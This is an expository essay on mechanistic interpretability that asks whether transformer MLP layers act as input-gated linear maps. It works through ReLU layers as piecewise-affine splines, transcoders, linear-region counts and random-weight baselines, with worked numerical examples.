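# Are MLP Computations Well Described as Input-Gated Linear Maps?

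## What an MLP layer computes and what the question asks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer is one of the two main components of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Attention, the other main component, moves information between tokens. The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), MLP layers typically hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so a full explanation of a language model has to cover them.

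One account treats the MLP layer as a linear map whose coefficients depend on the input. The input opens some gates and shuts others, and with those gates fixed, the map is linear. This account is appealing because linear maps are easy to analyze. Their effects add up, and a given change in the input has the same effect whatever the starting input. Whether the account is a good one depends heavily on how much it is expected to explain.

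### The layer and its formulas

Write x for a token's vector as it enters the layer. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, x has 768 entries and the layer has 3,072 hidden units, or neurons. A layer with the simplest activation function, ReLU, computes

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Row i of W₁ holds the weights with which neuron i reads from the input, and column i of W₂ holds the weights with which it writes to the output. The transformer then adds f(x) to x. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the token's running vector (the residual stream) is therefore at any depth the sum of its starting value and everything the earlier components wrote, if one ignores a rescaling step between them.

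Many models replace ReLU with a smoother function. GELU(z) is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish(z) is z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). ReLU has the same form, since it multiplies z by 1 when z is positive and by 0 otherwise. In all three functions, the gate is the number that multiplies the linear term z, and it is computed from the input. At z = 1 the gate is 1 for ReLU, 0.84 for GELU and 0.73 for Swish; at z = −1 it is 0, 0.16 and 0.27. The GELU and Swish gates are never exactly 0 or 1, so a neuron with negative z still has a small nonzero output.

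Current language models mostly use a third design, SwiGLU, which Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe as the default. The formula, without biases, comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

f(x) = W₂ [Swish(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now computes a gate, Swish(gᵢ·x), from a row of G and a linear term, uᵢ·x, from a row of U, and multiplies them. The gate has no upper limit, so it can amplify the linear term as well as pass or block it. This design was chosen because it performed well, not because it was easier to interpret. Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by the third matrix, and the model still predicted held-out text better than the ReLU version (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better).

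Suppose a ReLU layer has two inputs, two neurons, two outputs and no biases. The first neuron has pre-activation x₁ − x₂ and output weights (1, 2); the second has pre-activation x₁ + x₂ and output weights (0, 1). At x = (3, 1) the pre-activations are 2 and 4, so both gates are 1 and the output is 2·(1, 2) + 4·(0, 1) = (2, 8). Near that point the two outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, has rows (1, −1) and (3, −1). It gives the response to very small changes in the input, so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the outputs by 0.1 and 0.3.

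At x = (1, −3), the second neuron's pre-activation is −2, so its gate is 0 and the Jacobian's rows become (1, −1) and (2, −2). Small changes to the input can now move the output only along the direction (1, 2). A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output, so this Jacobian has rank 1, while the earlier one has rank 2.

### Why researchers train substitutes

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior through its internal computations. This is hard with individual neurons, which seem the obvious units to start from, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate rather than a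 single dedicated "red" neuron, and each of the three has other uses. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction or learned unit that is active on few inputs and is meant to stand for one concept.

Researchers have responded by training wider, sparser models to stand in for parts of the network. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few learned features:

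z = ReLU(Eh + c),  ĥ = Dz + d

The vector z has far more entries than h. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. But an SAE splits up a vector, which is only the result of a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that tracing how an SAE feature before the MLP layer affects one after it still requires going through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and that the answer holds for one input at a time.

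Their alternative is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active MLP that imitates the whole input-output map of the original layer. The formula hardly changes:

z(x) = ReLU(Ex + c),  T(x) = Dz(x) + d

Training minimizes |f(x) − T(x)|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x), so the transcoder has to reproduce the layer's output from the layer's input, and λ sets how strongly feature activations are penalized. Two numbers summarize the outcome. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Reconstruction error is the distance between the transcoder's output and the layer's. Papers report it as a mean squared error or as the fraction of the output's variance left unexplained.

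Changing the target helps in a model where the correct features are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a network whose MLP output is by construction a sum of a few known vectors. On that network, a transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and its features were closer to the true vectors. Results in ordinary language models are mixed. Shi and colleagues report that Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three small models, while Google's Gemma Scope project found transcoders strictly worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

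Newer evidence also suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only each layer's most active neurons and added a trained linear correction. The resulting model matched the original's next-token predictions more closely than transcoders did, even though its reconstruction error was much higher. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The neurons did worse than transcoders on very specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, and they were about as interpretable as transcoder features only at their strongest activations.

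A transcoder is an input-gated linear map, whatever the original layer computes. Each active feature contributes dᵢ(eᵢ·x + cᵢ), a map of rank 1, where eᵢ is a row of E and dᵢ is a column of D. With 40 features active, the transcoder is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) of rank at most 40. Other substitutes, such as sparse mixtures of linear transforms, use pieces of higher rank. Because these substitutes have this form by design, their success does not by itself show that the original layer has it too. The claim must be stated more precisely before their success can be used as evidence about the layer.

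### The bare claim is empty

Written out, the claim is that an MLP layer satisfies

f(x) = A(x)x + b(x)

with a matrix A(x) and a vector b(x) that depend on the input. For ReLU layers there is an exact and natural choice, constant over whole regions of inputs. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) accepts that result and then asks what kind of computation the regions implement. The equation alone cannot answer, because every function satisfies it. Take any f at all and any nonzero x, and set b(x) = 0 and

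A(x) = f(x)xᵀ / |x|²

Then A(x)x = f(x)(xᵀx)/|x|² = f(x). At x = 0, we set b(0) = f(0). The proof works for any f, including an MLP layer, a whole language model or a table of random numbers.

This matrix gives the correct output at x but can get the direction of the response wrong when x changes. In the small example above, at x = (3, 1), the matrix has rows (0.6, 0.2) and (2.4, 0.8), and it returns the output (2, 8). If x₂ rises by 0.1, both true outputs fall by 0.1, but multiplying the new input by the same matrix gives outputs that rise by 0.02 and 0.08.

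With two or more inputs, many other choices of A(x) also work, because adding any matrix that sends x to zero leaves A(x)x unchanged. Control engineers have long had the same freedom when they rewrite a nonlinear system as f(x) = A(x)x to reuse methods made for linear systems. Saluzzi (2025) notes in *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control* that such a form exists for any continuously differentiable f with f(0) = 0 and is not unique above one dimension. Different choices of A(x) can give better or worse controllers for the same system.

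Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let the coefficients of a linear model depend on the input and observed that, without further constraints, the result is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the various ways in which later models of this type also constrain their coefficients. A similar problem arises when researchers try to show that a network implements a given algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation between the two may be arbitrarily complex, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They got a perfect score on a language task this way from models with random weights.

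### Four conditions that give the claim content

So the claim has content only if it restricts A(x) and b(x). The four restrictions below serve to sort the evidence. They are not a standard list from the literature, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for something close to the third and fourth.

1. Limited stock: the maps A(x) all come from a limited stock of reusable parts. The third MLP layer of GPT-2 passes with a stock of one, since Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found that a single affine map explains 99.6 percent of the variance in its output. The ninth layer fails with a stock of one, at 22 percent.

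2. Simple gates: the numbers that select and scale the parts are simple functions of the input. A gate of the form φ(e·x − b), which Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, use, passes: it takes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. A gate that is itself a deep network fails, because the difficulty has only moved into the gate.

3. Right response: A(x) predicts how the output changes when the input changes. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (3, −1) passes at x = (3, 1) in the small example. A neuron that multiplies a single input by itself fails if one holds its gate fixed, since at x = 3 the fixed gate predicts a slope of 3 and the true slope is 6.

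4. Readable pieces: people can understand the parts and the gates. A transcoder feature in GPT-2 that Dunefsky and colleagues examined passes, because the tokens that excite it most include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Slavic surnames. In a blind inspection of 50 random features from another model's transcoder, they found a clear pattern in 41 and none in one, and that one fails.

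All four are matters of degree. How many maps count as a limited stock is partly a judgment call, and a layer that fails with one map might do well with twenty. Architecture alone doesn't determine how well a map fits. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, yet Whipp's single map explains 95 percent of the variance in GPT-2's second MLP layer and 45 percent in Pythia's. Replacing the layer with the map raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. Even the high scores need some care, since a few output coordinates with very large variance can inflate them. The scores also measure outputs on ordinary text, so they don't test right response.

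That last gap matters a good deal in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a variant of transcoders whose features also write to later layers. The replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. For any single prompt, they could make the outputs match exactly by adding the missing error back in as a constant, but they warn that this does not guarantee the same mechanism. The constant plays the role that b(x) can play in the bare equation. To check the mechanism, they disturb the model and see whether the replacement reacts in the same way. From here on, "faithful" describes a substitute that matches both the model's outputs and its responses to such disturbances.

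A model can also meet one condition while failing another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train their coefficients to agree with the model's derivatives, which pushes the coefficients toward describing correctly how the output responds to changes in the input. But they leave most of the modeling power to the network that produces the coefficients, so the gates are not simple. One can then predict how the output would change near a given input without having a short explanation of why the coefficients take the values they do there.

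## Why a ReLU layer is exactly a set of affine maps

For a ReLU layer, the natural choice of A(x) and b(x) follows from the layer's formula in two lines of algebra. It gives the right output at x and the right change in output when x changes slightly.

### From the formula to the matrix

Neuron i has the pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of W₁ and bᵢ is entry i of b₁. ReLU(zᵢ) equals sᵢzᵢ, where the gate sᵢ is 1 if zᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. Let D(x) be the matrix with these gates on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a vector by D(x) keeps the entries of the neurons that are on and sets the rest to zero, so

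ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = D(x)(W₁x + b₁)

Putting this into the layer's formula and multiplying out gives

f(x) = W₂D(x)W₁x + W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂

So A(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ and b(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂. Some papers write A(x) as W_out D(x) W_in. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2025) gives the corresponding formula for ReLU networks of any depth, with one diagonal matrix per layer.

D(x) changes only when some pre-activation changes sign. So two inputs with the same activation pattern (the list of which neurons are on) have the same D(x), and the layer applies exactly the same affine map to both. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern. Each neuron limits the region to one side of a flat boundary, where zᵢ = 0, so the region is convex with flat sides, though it may extend to infinity.

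### An example with two inputs and three neurons

Take a layer with these pre-activations:

z₁ = x₁,  z₂ = x₂,  z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 2

Let the neurons' output weights be (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 3), and let b₂ be zero. On a sheet of paper with x₁ running to the right and x₂ running up, neuron 1 switches at the vertical axis and is on to the right of it. Neuron 2 switches at the horizontal axis and is on above it. Neuron 3 switches at the line that slopes down through (0, 2) and (2, 0), and it is on above that line. The three lines cut the plane into seven regions:

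| Neurons on | Signs of x₁ and x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | Rows of A(x) | b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | both negative | below 2 | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | positive, negative | below 2 | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | negative, positive | below 2 | (0, 2) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | both positive | below 2 | (1, 2) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | positive, negative | above 2 | (0, −1) and (4, 3) | (2, −6) |
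| 2 and 3 | negative, positive | above 2 | (−1, 1) and (3, 3) | (2, −6) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | both positive | above 2 | (0, 1) and (4, 3) | (2, −6) |

Three gates have eight possible patterns, but only seven occur. Neuron 3 cannot be on alone, because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 2. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, found that only three of the four possible patterns exist in a network with two neurons whose boundaries are parallel. In large layers, the gap between possible and actual patterns matters a great deal for counting regions, the subject of the next section.

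In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), only neurons 1 and 2 are on. D(x) has 1, 1, 0 on its diagonal, so D(x)W₁ has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). W₂ has rows (1, 2, −1) and (1, 0, 3), so the product W₂D(x)W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (1, 0). The constant is zero. Across the sloping line, all three gates are 1, so D(x)W₁ equals W₁, whose last row is (1, 1). The product then has rows (0, 1) and (4, 3), and the constant is −2 times neuron 3's output weights, or (2, −6).

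The two maps have different formulas, but they agree on the boundary. Each point on it has the form (t, 2 − t), with t between 0 and 2. The triangle's map gives the outputs t + 2(2 − t) = 4 − t and t. The map on the other side gives the same outputs, since (2 − t) + 2 = 4 − t and 4t + 3(2 − t) − 6 = t.

### Crossing a boundary

Subtracting the triangle's matrix from its neighbor's leaves a matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (3, 3). Both rows are multiples of neuron 3's input weights, (1, 1), so the change has rank 1. Both columns equal the neuron's output weights, (−1, 3).

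If any neuron i switches on and no other gate changes, A(x) gains the matrix vᵢwᵢᵀ and b(x) gains bᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is column i of W₂. Together these changes add the term vᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) to the output. This term is zero exactly where the neuron switches. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rank-1 change for ReLU networks of any depth.

Rank-1 differences also arise outside neural networks. *Detecting invariant expanding cones for generating word sets to identify chaos* (2020), a paper on dynamical systems, considers maps with two linear pieces that meet along a flat boundary. Continuity alone forces the two matrices of such a map to differ by a rank-1 term. In a single ReLU layer, this term is also the same all along a neuron's boundary. In the table, switching neuron 3 on adds the matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (3, 3) whether neuron 1, neuron 2 or both are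 already on. In a deeper network, the term can vary along the boundary because it also depends on the gates in the other layers.

The seven matrices are therefore sums of only three rank-1 parts. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, make the related point that a network's affine maps are "highly coupled" because the whole function must be continuous, and that such networks can represent far fewer functions than freely chosen maps could. A ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons builds all its maps from 3,072 parts, and each gate only compares one weighted sum with zero. The layer therefore meets the condition that gates be simple, and it meets the condition that the stock of parts be limited if a few thousand counts as limited. But the parts are just the neurons, many of which are polysemantic, so the exact description doesn't by itself make them interpretable.

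### The matrix gives the layer's response

Inside a region, D(x) is constant, so differentiating the formula gives the Jacobian W₂D(x)W₁, which is the matrix A(x). On a boundary, the Jacobian generally does not exist because the slopes on the two sides differ. *LipBaB* (2021), which deals with how sharply a ReLU network's output can change, defines the Jacobian only where every ReLU has a derivative. This hardly matters in practice because boundaries have no volume. Abad and colleagues note that a randomly chosen input lies on one with probability zero, or close to zero in finite-precision arithmetic.

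The condition on right response therefore holds exactly for changes of any size within a region, since no gate switches. Once a gate switches, the old matrix can be badly wrong. At (1, 0.8) in the example, the output is (2.6, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the output by (0.1, 0.1), as the triangle's matrix predicts. If x₁ rises by 0.5 instead, the matrix predicts a change of (0.5, 0.5), but neuron 3 switches on and the true change is (0.2, 1.4).

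Requiring one affine map to work throughout a region also removes the freedom to choose among many maps, which made the bare equation empty. Only one affine map gives the right outputs across the whole region. Abad and colleagues point out that for n inputs, n + 1 points in the region are enough to determine it, provided they don't all lie in one hyperplane. A ReLU layer with 768 inputs, as in GPT-2 small, would need 769 points.

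### Layers as splines

A spline is a function made by joining simple pieces, and mathematicians have long used splines to approximate complicated curves. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, and in an expanded version, *Mad Max* (2018), showed that a large class of neural networks consists of splines with affine pieces. Fitting such a spline is normally hard, because one has to choose both the pieces and the regions where they apply. The difficulty disappears for a max-affine spline, which takes the largest of several affine functions:

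s(x) = max over r of (aᵣ·x + cᵣ)

The regions no longer need to be specified separately, since piece r applies wherever it is the largest. Functions of this form are convex, meaning that their slope never decreases along any straight path. Conversely, every continuous, convex function with finitely many affine pieces has this form.

A ReLU neuron, max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), is a max-affine spline with two pieces. Max-pooling, which image networks use to keep the largest number in a group, has one piece for each member of the group. For a group of two it computes max(x₁, x₂), whose matrix is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger. The input again selects a linear map, but the gate compares the two entries with each other rather than with zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk call a stack of max-affine splines, one per output, a max-affine spline operator (MASO). In an MLP layer, the ReLU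 and the linear map before it form a MASO with two pieces per neuron.

The full MLP layer also has the second matrix, W₂. A linear map is a MASO too, with only one piece per output, but chaining two MASOs doesn't always give another, because the second can have negative weights. In the example, if both coordinates of the input rise together from (0.5, 0.5), the first output rises by 3 per unit before the sloping line and by only 1 per unit after it, because neuron 3 contributes to it with weight −1. The slope of a maximum of affine functions can't fall like this, so the first output isn't such a maximum. The second output is, because it has no negative weights. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the chain as a whole still has affine pieces, even where it isn't convex.

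This carries over to deep networks. Each layer is affine for a given activation pattern, so their composition is also affine, and its matrix is the product of the layers' matrices. A later layer's boundaries bend in the original input space because the earlier layers apply different affine maps in different regions. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem for a chain of such layers, which divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides and applies one affine map on each. Balestriero and colleagues say that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although the networks they study serve as building blocks in them. In a transformer with ReLU, the exact result applies to a single MLP layer as a function of its own input vector. Adding the input back afterward, as transformers do, only adds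 the identity matrix to A(x).

### The affine map as a template

Balestriero and Baraniuk also interpret each row of A(x) as a template. Output j is the inner product of row j with x, plus entry j of b(x), and they read the inner product as a measure of how well the input matches the template. An image classifier has one template per class and picks the class with the highest output. Unusually, the templates change with the image. The same reading works for an MLP layer, even though its outputs are not classes, because any direction u in the output has the template A(x)ᵀu.

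The template for an output is its gradient, so one run of backpropagation (the standard method for computing derivatives in a network) finds it. Image researchers were already plotting these gradients as saliency maps to show which pixels a classifier's decision depends on. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the gradient and its constant reproduce the output exactly for networks with affine pieces, but give only a first-order approximation for other networks.

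The constant b(x) can matter as much as the template, or more. In the example, the first output at (2, 1) is 3. The inner product of its template, (0, 1), with the input contributes 1, and b(x) contributes the other 2. Balestriero and Baraniuk measured the effect in a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trained with biases and batch normalization (a rescaling step between layers), the network classified 80.6 percent of the test images correctly. When they dropped the constant and used only the inner products, accuracy fell to 34.6 percent. A network trained with neither biases nor batch normalization, which has no such constant, reached 76.0 percent. So templates can be enough, but they leave out much of the decision in a network that has learned to use its constants.

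A good match also doesn't have to mean that the network has learned something general. Balestriero and Baraniuk derived the optimal templates for an idealized network that can choose them separately for each training image, with a limit on their total size. The template for the correct class is a scaled copy of the image, and the templates for the other classes are scaled negatives of it. Every row of A(x) is therefore a multiple of x. If the constant is zero, A(x) is the matrix f(x)xᵀ/|x|², which satisfies the bare equation for any function. On handwritten digits, their larger network came closer to this pattern than their smaller one.

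### The region as a code

Vector quantization is an old compression method that divides the space of possible vectors into cells and stores only the number of the cell that a vector falls in. A max-affine spline does the same sorting when it picks its largest piece. The match with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of several centers, is exact if the constants are right. Since

|x − aᵣ|² = |x|² − 2(aᵣ·x − ½|aᵣ|²)

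and |x|² is the same for every r, the nearest center is the one with the largest aᵣ·x − ½|aᵣ|². A max-affine spline with cᵣ = −½|aᵣ|² therefore sorts inputs exactly as k-means does with centers aᵣ. For neuron 3 in the example the pieces are 0 and (1, 1)·x − 2, so the centers would be (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the constant would have to be −1. The actual constant, −2, moves the boundary further from the origin. Training does not enforce the k-means value, so the correspondence with nearest centers is usually loose, but the sorting into cells is always there.

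In a ReLU layer, each neuron contributes one binary digit, which records whether it is active, and the digits together identify the region containing the input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) calls this string of digits a spline code. The code selects an affine map, which the layer applies to the exact input, whereas ordinary quantization replaces every input in a region with one stored vector. *From Hard to Soft* (2018) extends the idea to smooth activations, where the choice between affine maps becomes a matter of degree.

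Codes also let us compare inputs by counting the neurons whose gates differ. Balestriero and Baraniuk used this distance to find the nearest neighbors of test images in a small convolutional network. The neighbors had similar colors and shapes in the first layer, but in later layers they mostly belonged to the same class, whatever their color or shape. Black and colleagues grouped the codes of text tokens in GPT-2 small and found recognizable clusters, including one for decimal points in numbers and one for references to figures and tables.

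### Random weights give an exact description too

The derivation of W₂D(x)W₁ holds for any weights. A layer with random W₁ and W₂ would also have linear regions, rank-1 changes at the boundaries, templates and codes, all just as exact. Exactness is therefore no evidence that a trained layer has few pieces or meaningful ones. The form also doesn't much restrict what a layer can compute unless the number of neurons is limited. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a layer of this kind can approximate any continuous function, with a bound on the squared error that is inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

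Understanding a particular trained network requires comparing it with an untrained one. Balestriero and Baraniuk repeated their nearest-neighbor search on a network with random weights and on one trained with shuffled labels. In the early layers, both grouped the images much as the properly trained network did, so we can learn little about what training achieved from the similar colors and shapes among first-layer neighbors.

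Black and colleagues found a difference that did depend on training. They took pairs of images in an image classifier and measured how densely the boundaries lie between them, dividing the number of gates that differed by the distance between the images' activation vectors. In the trained network, boundaries were less dense between images of the same class than between images of different classes. This gap was small, although it grew in the later layers, and the untrained network had no such gap. This is some evidence that training places boundaries where meanings change. Yet Black and colleagues concede that regions are much harder to reason about than directions, and that they had not found a way to break the description into features that people could understand one at a time.

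## How many linear regions there are and how fast the map changes

A ReLU layer with two inputs and three neurons has seven regions, few enough to list in a table. A layer the size of those in a language model has far more regions than we could reach by running any amount of text through the model. A list of affine maps that long would explain nothing, but the description's usefulness depends on how much the maps differ from one another, which the number of regions doesn't measure.

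### Counting the regions of one layer

Each neuron switches along a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, give the classical formula, Zaslavsky's theorem, for the most regions that n hyperplanes can cut in d dimensions:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Adding lines to a plane one at a time shows where the formula comes from. A fourth line crosses each of the first three once. The three crossing points divide the new line into four pieces, and each piece splits an old region in two, so the number of regions rises from 7 to 11. The same argument in d dimensions gives R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1).

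For three neurons and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. GPT-2 small uses GELU, but the count applies to a ReLU layer of the same shape, with n = 3,072 and d = 768. The last term, C(3072, 768), is about 2.9 × 10⁷⁴⁸. Near the end of the sum, each term is about a third of the next, so the whole sum is about 4.3 × 10⁷⁴⁸, or roughly 10⁷⁴⁹. The 3,072 gates have nearly 10⁹²⁵ conceivable activation patterns, so almost all of them are impossible.

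The count depends heavily on how many dimensions the inputs fill. *Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in MLPs with one hidden layer, the number of regions grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary. The formula gives the following maximums for flat slices through the input space of the GPT-2-shaped layer:

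| Dimensions of the slice | Most regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 4,720,129 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10¹⁰⁹ |
| 768 | about 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |

The 50-dimensional slice is probably the closest to real text. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* found that 50 directions capture more than 95 percent of the variance in the inputs to GPT-2 small's MLP layers. Even in this slice, ten trillion (10¹³) tokens of text could land in at most that many regions, so nearly all the regions would stay empty.

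A single trained layer also has the same number of regions as a random layer of the same shape, unless training produces an exact coincidence among the weights. The number of regions reaches its maximum whenever the hyperplanes are in general position, which roughly means that no two are parallel and no more than d of them pass through one point. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) points out that random hyperplanes almost always satisfy this condition.

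### Deep networks could have exponentially many regions, but usually don't

In a deep network, each layer can divide the regions that earlier layers made. Su and Liu's example has two inputs and two layers of three neurons each. The first layer makes 7 regions, and the second can divide each into at most 7, for a maximum of 49.

Repeated multiplication of this kind gives exponential growth, and a simple construction achieves it. Two ReLU neurons can compute

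t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

This function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy of the same layer gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) discusses a version by Matus Telgarsky that needs only 3n + 4 neurons for 2ⁿ peaks, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024. But when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights and biases, the number of linear pieces dropped sharply.

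They then proved that in a typical network before training, with random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons. Depth increases this number only by adding neurons. A neuron adds a boundary only where its pre-activation crosses zero, and crossing zero many times along one segment requires very large slopes or carefully coordinated weights. A random neuron has neither, so it crosses about once. Hanin and Rolnick also proved that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least some constant divided by the number of neurons.

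Their other paper extends the first result to whole volumes. For a network with d inputs and N ≥ d neurons, the average number of activation patterns per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the sizes of the slopes and the spread of the biases. The bound has no separate term for depth and is close to the count for a single layer of N neurons.

These theorems apply to random networks, or to trained ones whose slopes and biases stay moderate. Hanin and Rolnick also measured regions during training, using small ReLU networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits with 95 to 98 percent accuracy on new images. Along lines through the input space, they counted about one region per neuron at the start. The count dipped early in training and then recovered, but never moved far from its starting value. The average distance from 10,000 random points to the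 nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude because the networks had many tiny regions as well as large ones.

Recognizing digits might not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on a task that rewards having more, memorizing random labels for random points in a plane. Their network had three layers of 32 neurons, for which the theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Training increased the number of regions by a small factor at most. When there were too many points to memorize, the network failed to learn them rather than forming more regions.

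All of these networks were small and had no attention. The 2026 work on transformers is mostly about the maximum number of regions. Su and Liu show that when attention picks a single token instead of averaging over many, this maximum grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent proportional to depth. As with MLPs, a trained transformer may have far fewer regions than the maximum.

### Boundaries are close, yet the map changes slowly

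Two idealized calculations show that we can infer little about the maps from the number of linear regions. Both assume a ReLU layer with GPT-2's dimensions, no biases, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. A trained layer violates these assumptions, so the results are only a baseline.

To find the distance to the nearest boundary, note that without biases, neuron i switches where wᵢ·x = 0. The distance from x to that hyperplane is |wᵢ·x|/|wᵢ|, which equals |x| times the absolute value of the cosine between wᵢ and x. For random weights in d dimensions, this cosine is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Its absolute value therefore has density √(2d/π) near zero, or about 22.1 for d = 768. The expected number of boundaries within a small distance t|x| of the input is

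n·√(2d/π)·t = 3,072 × 22.1 × t ≈ 67,900 t

The nearest boundary is therefore at t ≈ 1/67,900 on average, about 0.0015 percent of the input's length. This distance is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, the same scaling that Hanin and Rolnick found.

This is the distance in the most sensitive direction. A step in a random direction has to be about 70 times longer, or 0.1 percent of the input's length, to flip the first gate. Even rounding the input to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would flip one or two of the 3,072 gates.

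The second calculation compares the matrices at two inputs x and x′ separated by an angle θ. Each matrix is a sum of rank-1 terms, A(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x)vᵢwᵢᵀ, where sᵢ(x) is the gate of neuron i. The cosine between two matrices is the cosine between the vectors that list their entries. Terms from different neurons have inner product (vᵢ·vⱼ)(wᵢ·wⱼ), which averages to zero because the output weights are independent. So only neurons that are on at both inputs contribute, and the cosine is approximately the number of neurons on at both inputs divided by the number on at x.

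A random neuron is on at x with probability ½. To find the probability that it is on at both inputs, look only at the plane that contains x and x′. Within this plane, the neuron's input weights point in a uniformly random direction. The neuron is on at x if that direction falls within 90 degrees of x, which is a half-circle, and on at x′ if it falls in another half-circle, turned by θ. The two half-circles overlap in an arc of length π − θ out of the full 2π. The cosine is therefore

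[(π − θ)/2π] / ½ = 1 − θ/π

For inputs 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) apart, this gives a cosine of 0.97, although about 98 gates have flipped. Two unrelated inputs in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so they disagree on about half of all gates. The cosine between their maps is still about 0.5, so the maps are far from independent.

Even at a cosine of 0.97, using the matrix from x to predict how the output at x′ responds to a small random change would give an error about 25 percent as long as the true response. For unrelated inputs, the error would be as long as the response.

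The value of 0.5 has a simple source. Let S(x) be the diagonal matrix with +1 for each neuron that is on and −1 for each neuron that is off. Then D(x) = ½I + ½S(x), and

A(x) = ½W₂W₁ + ½W₂S(x)W₁

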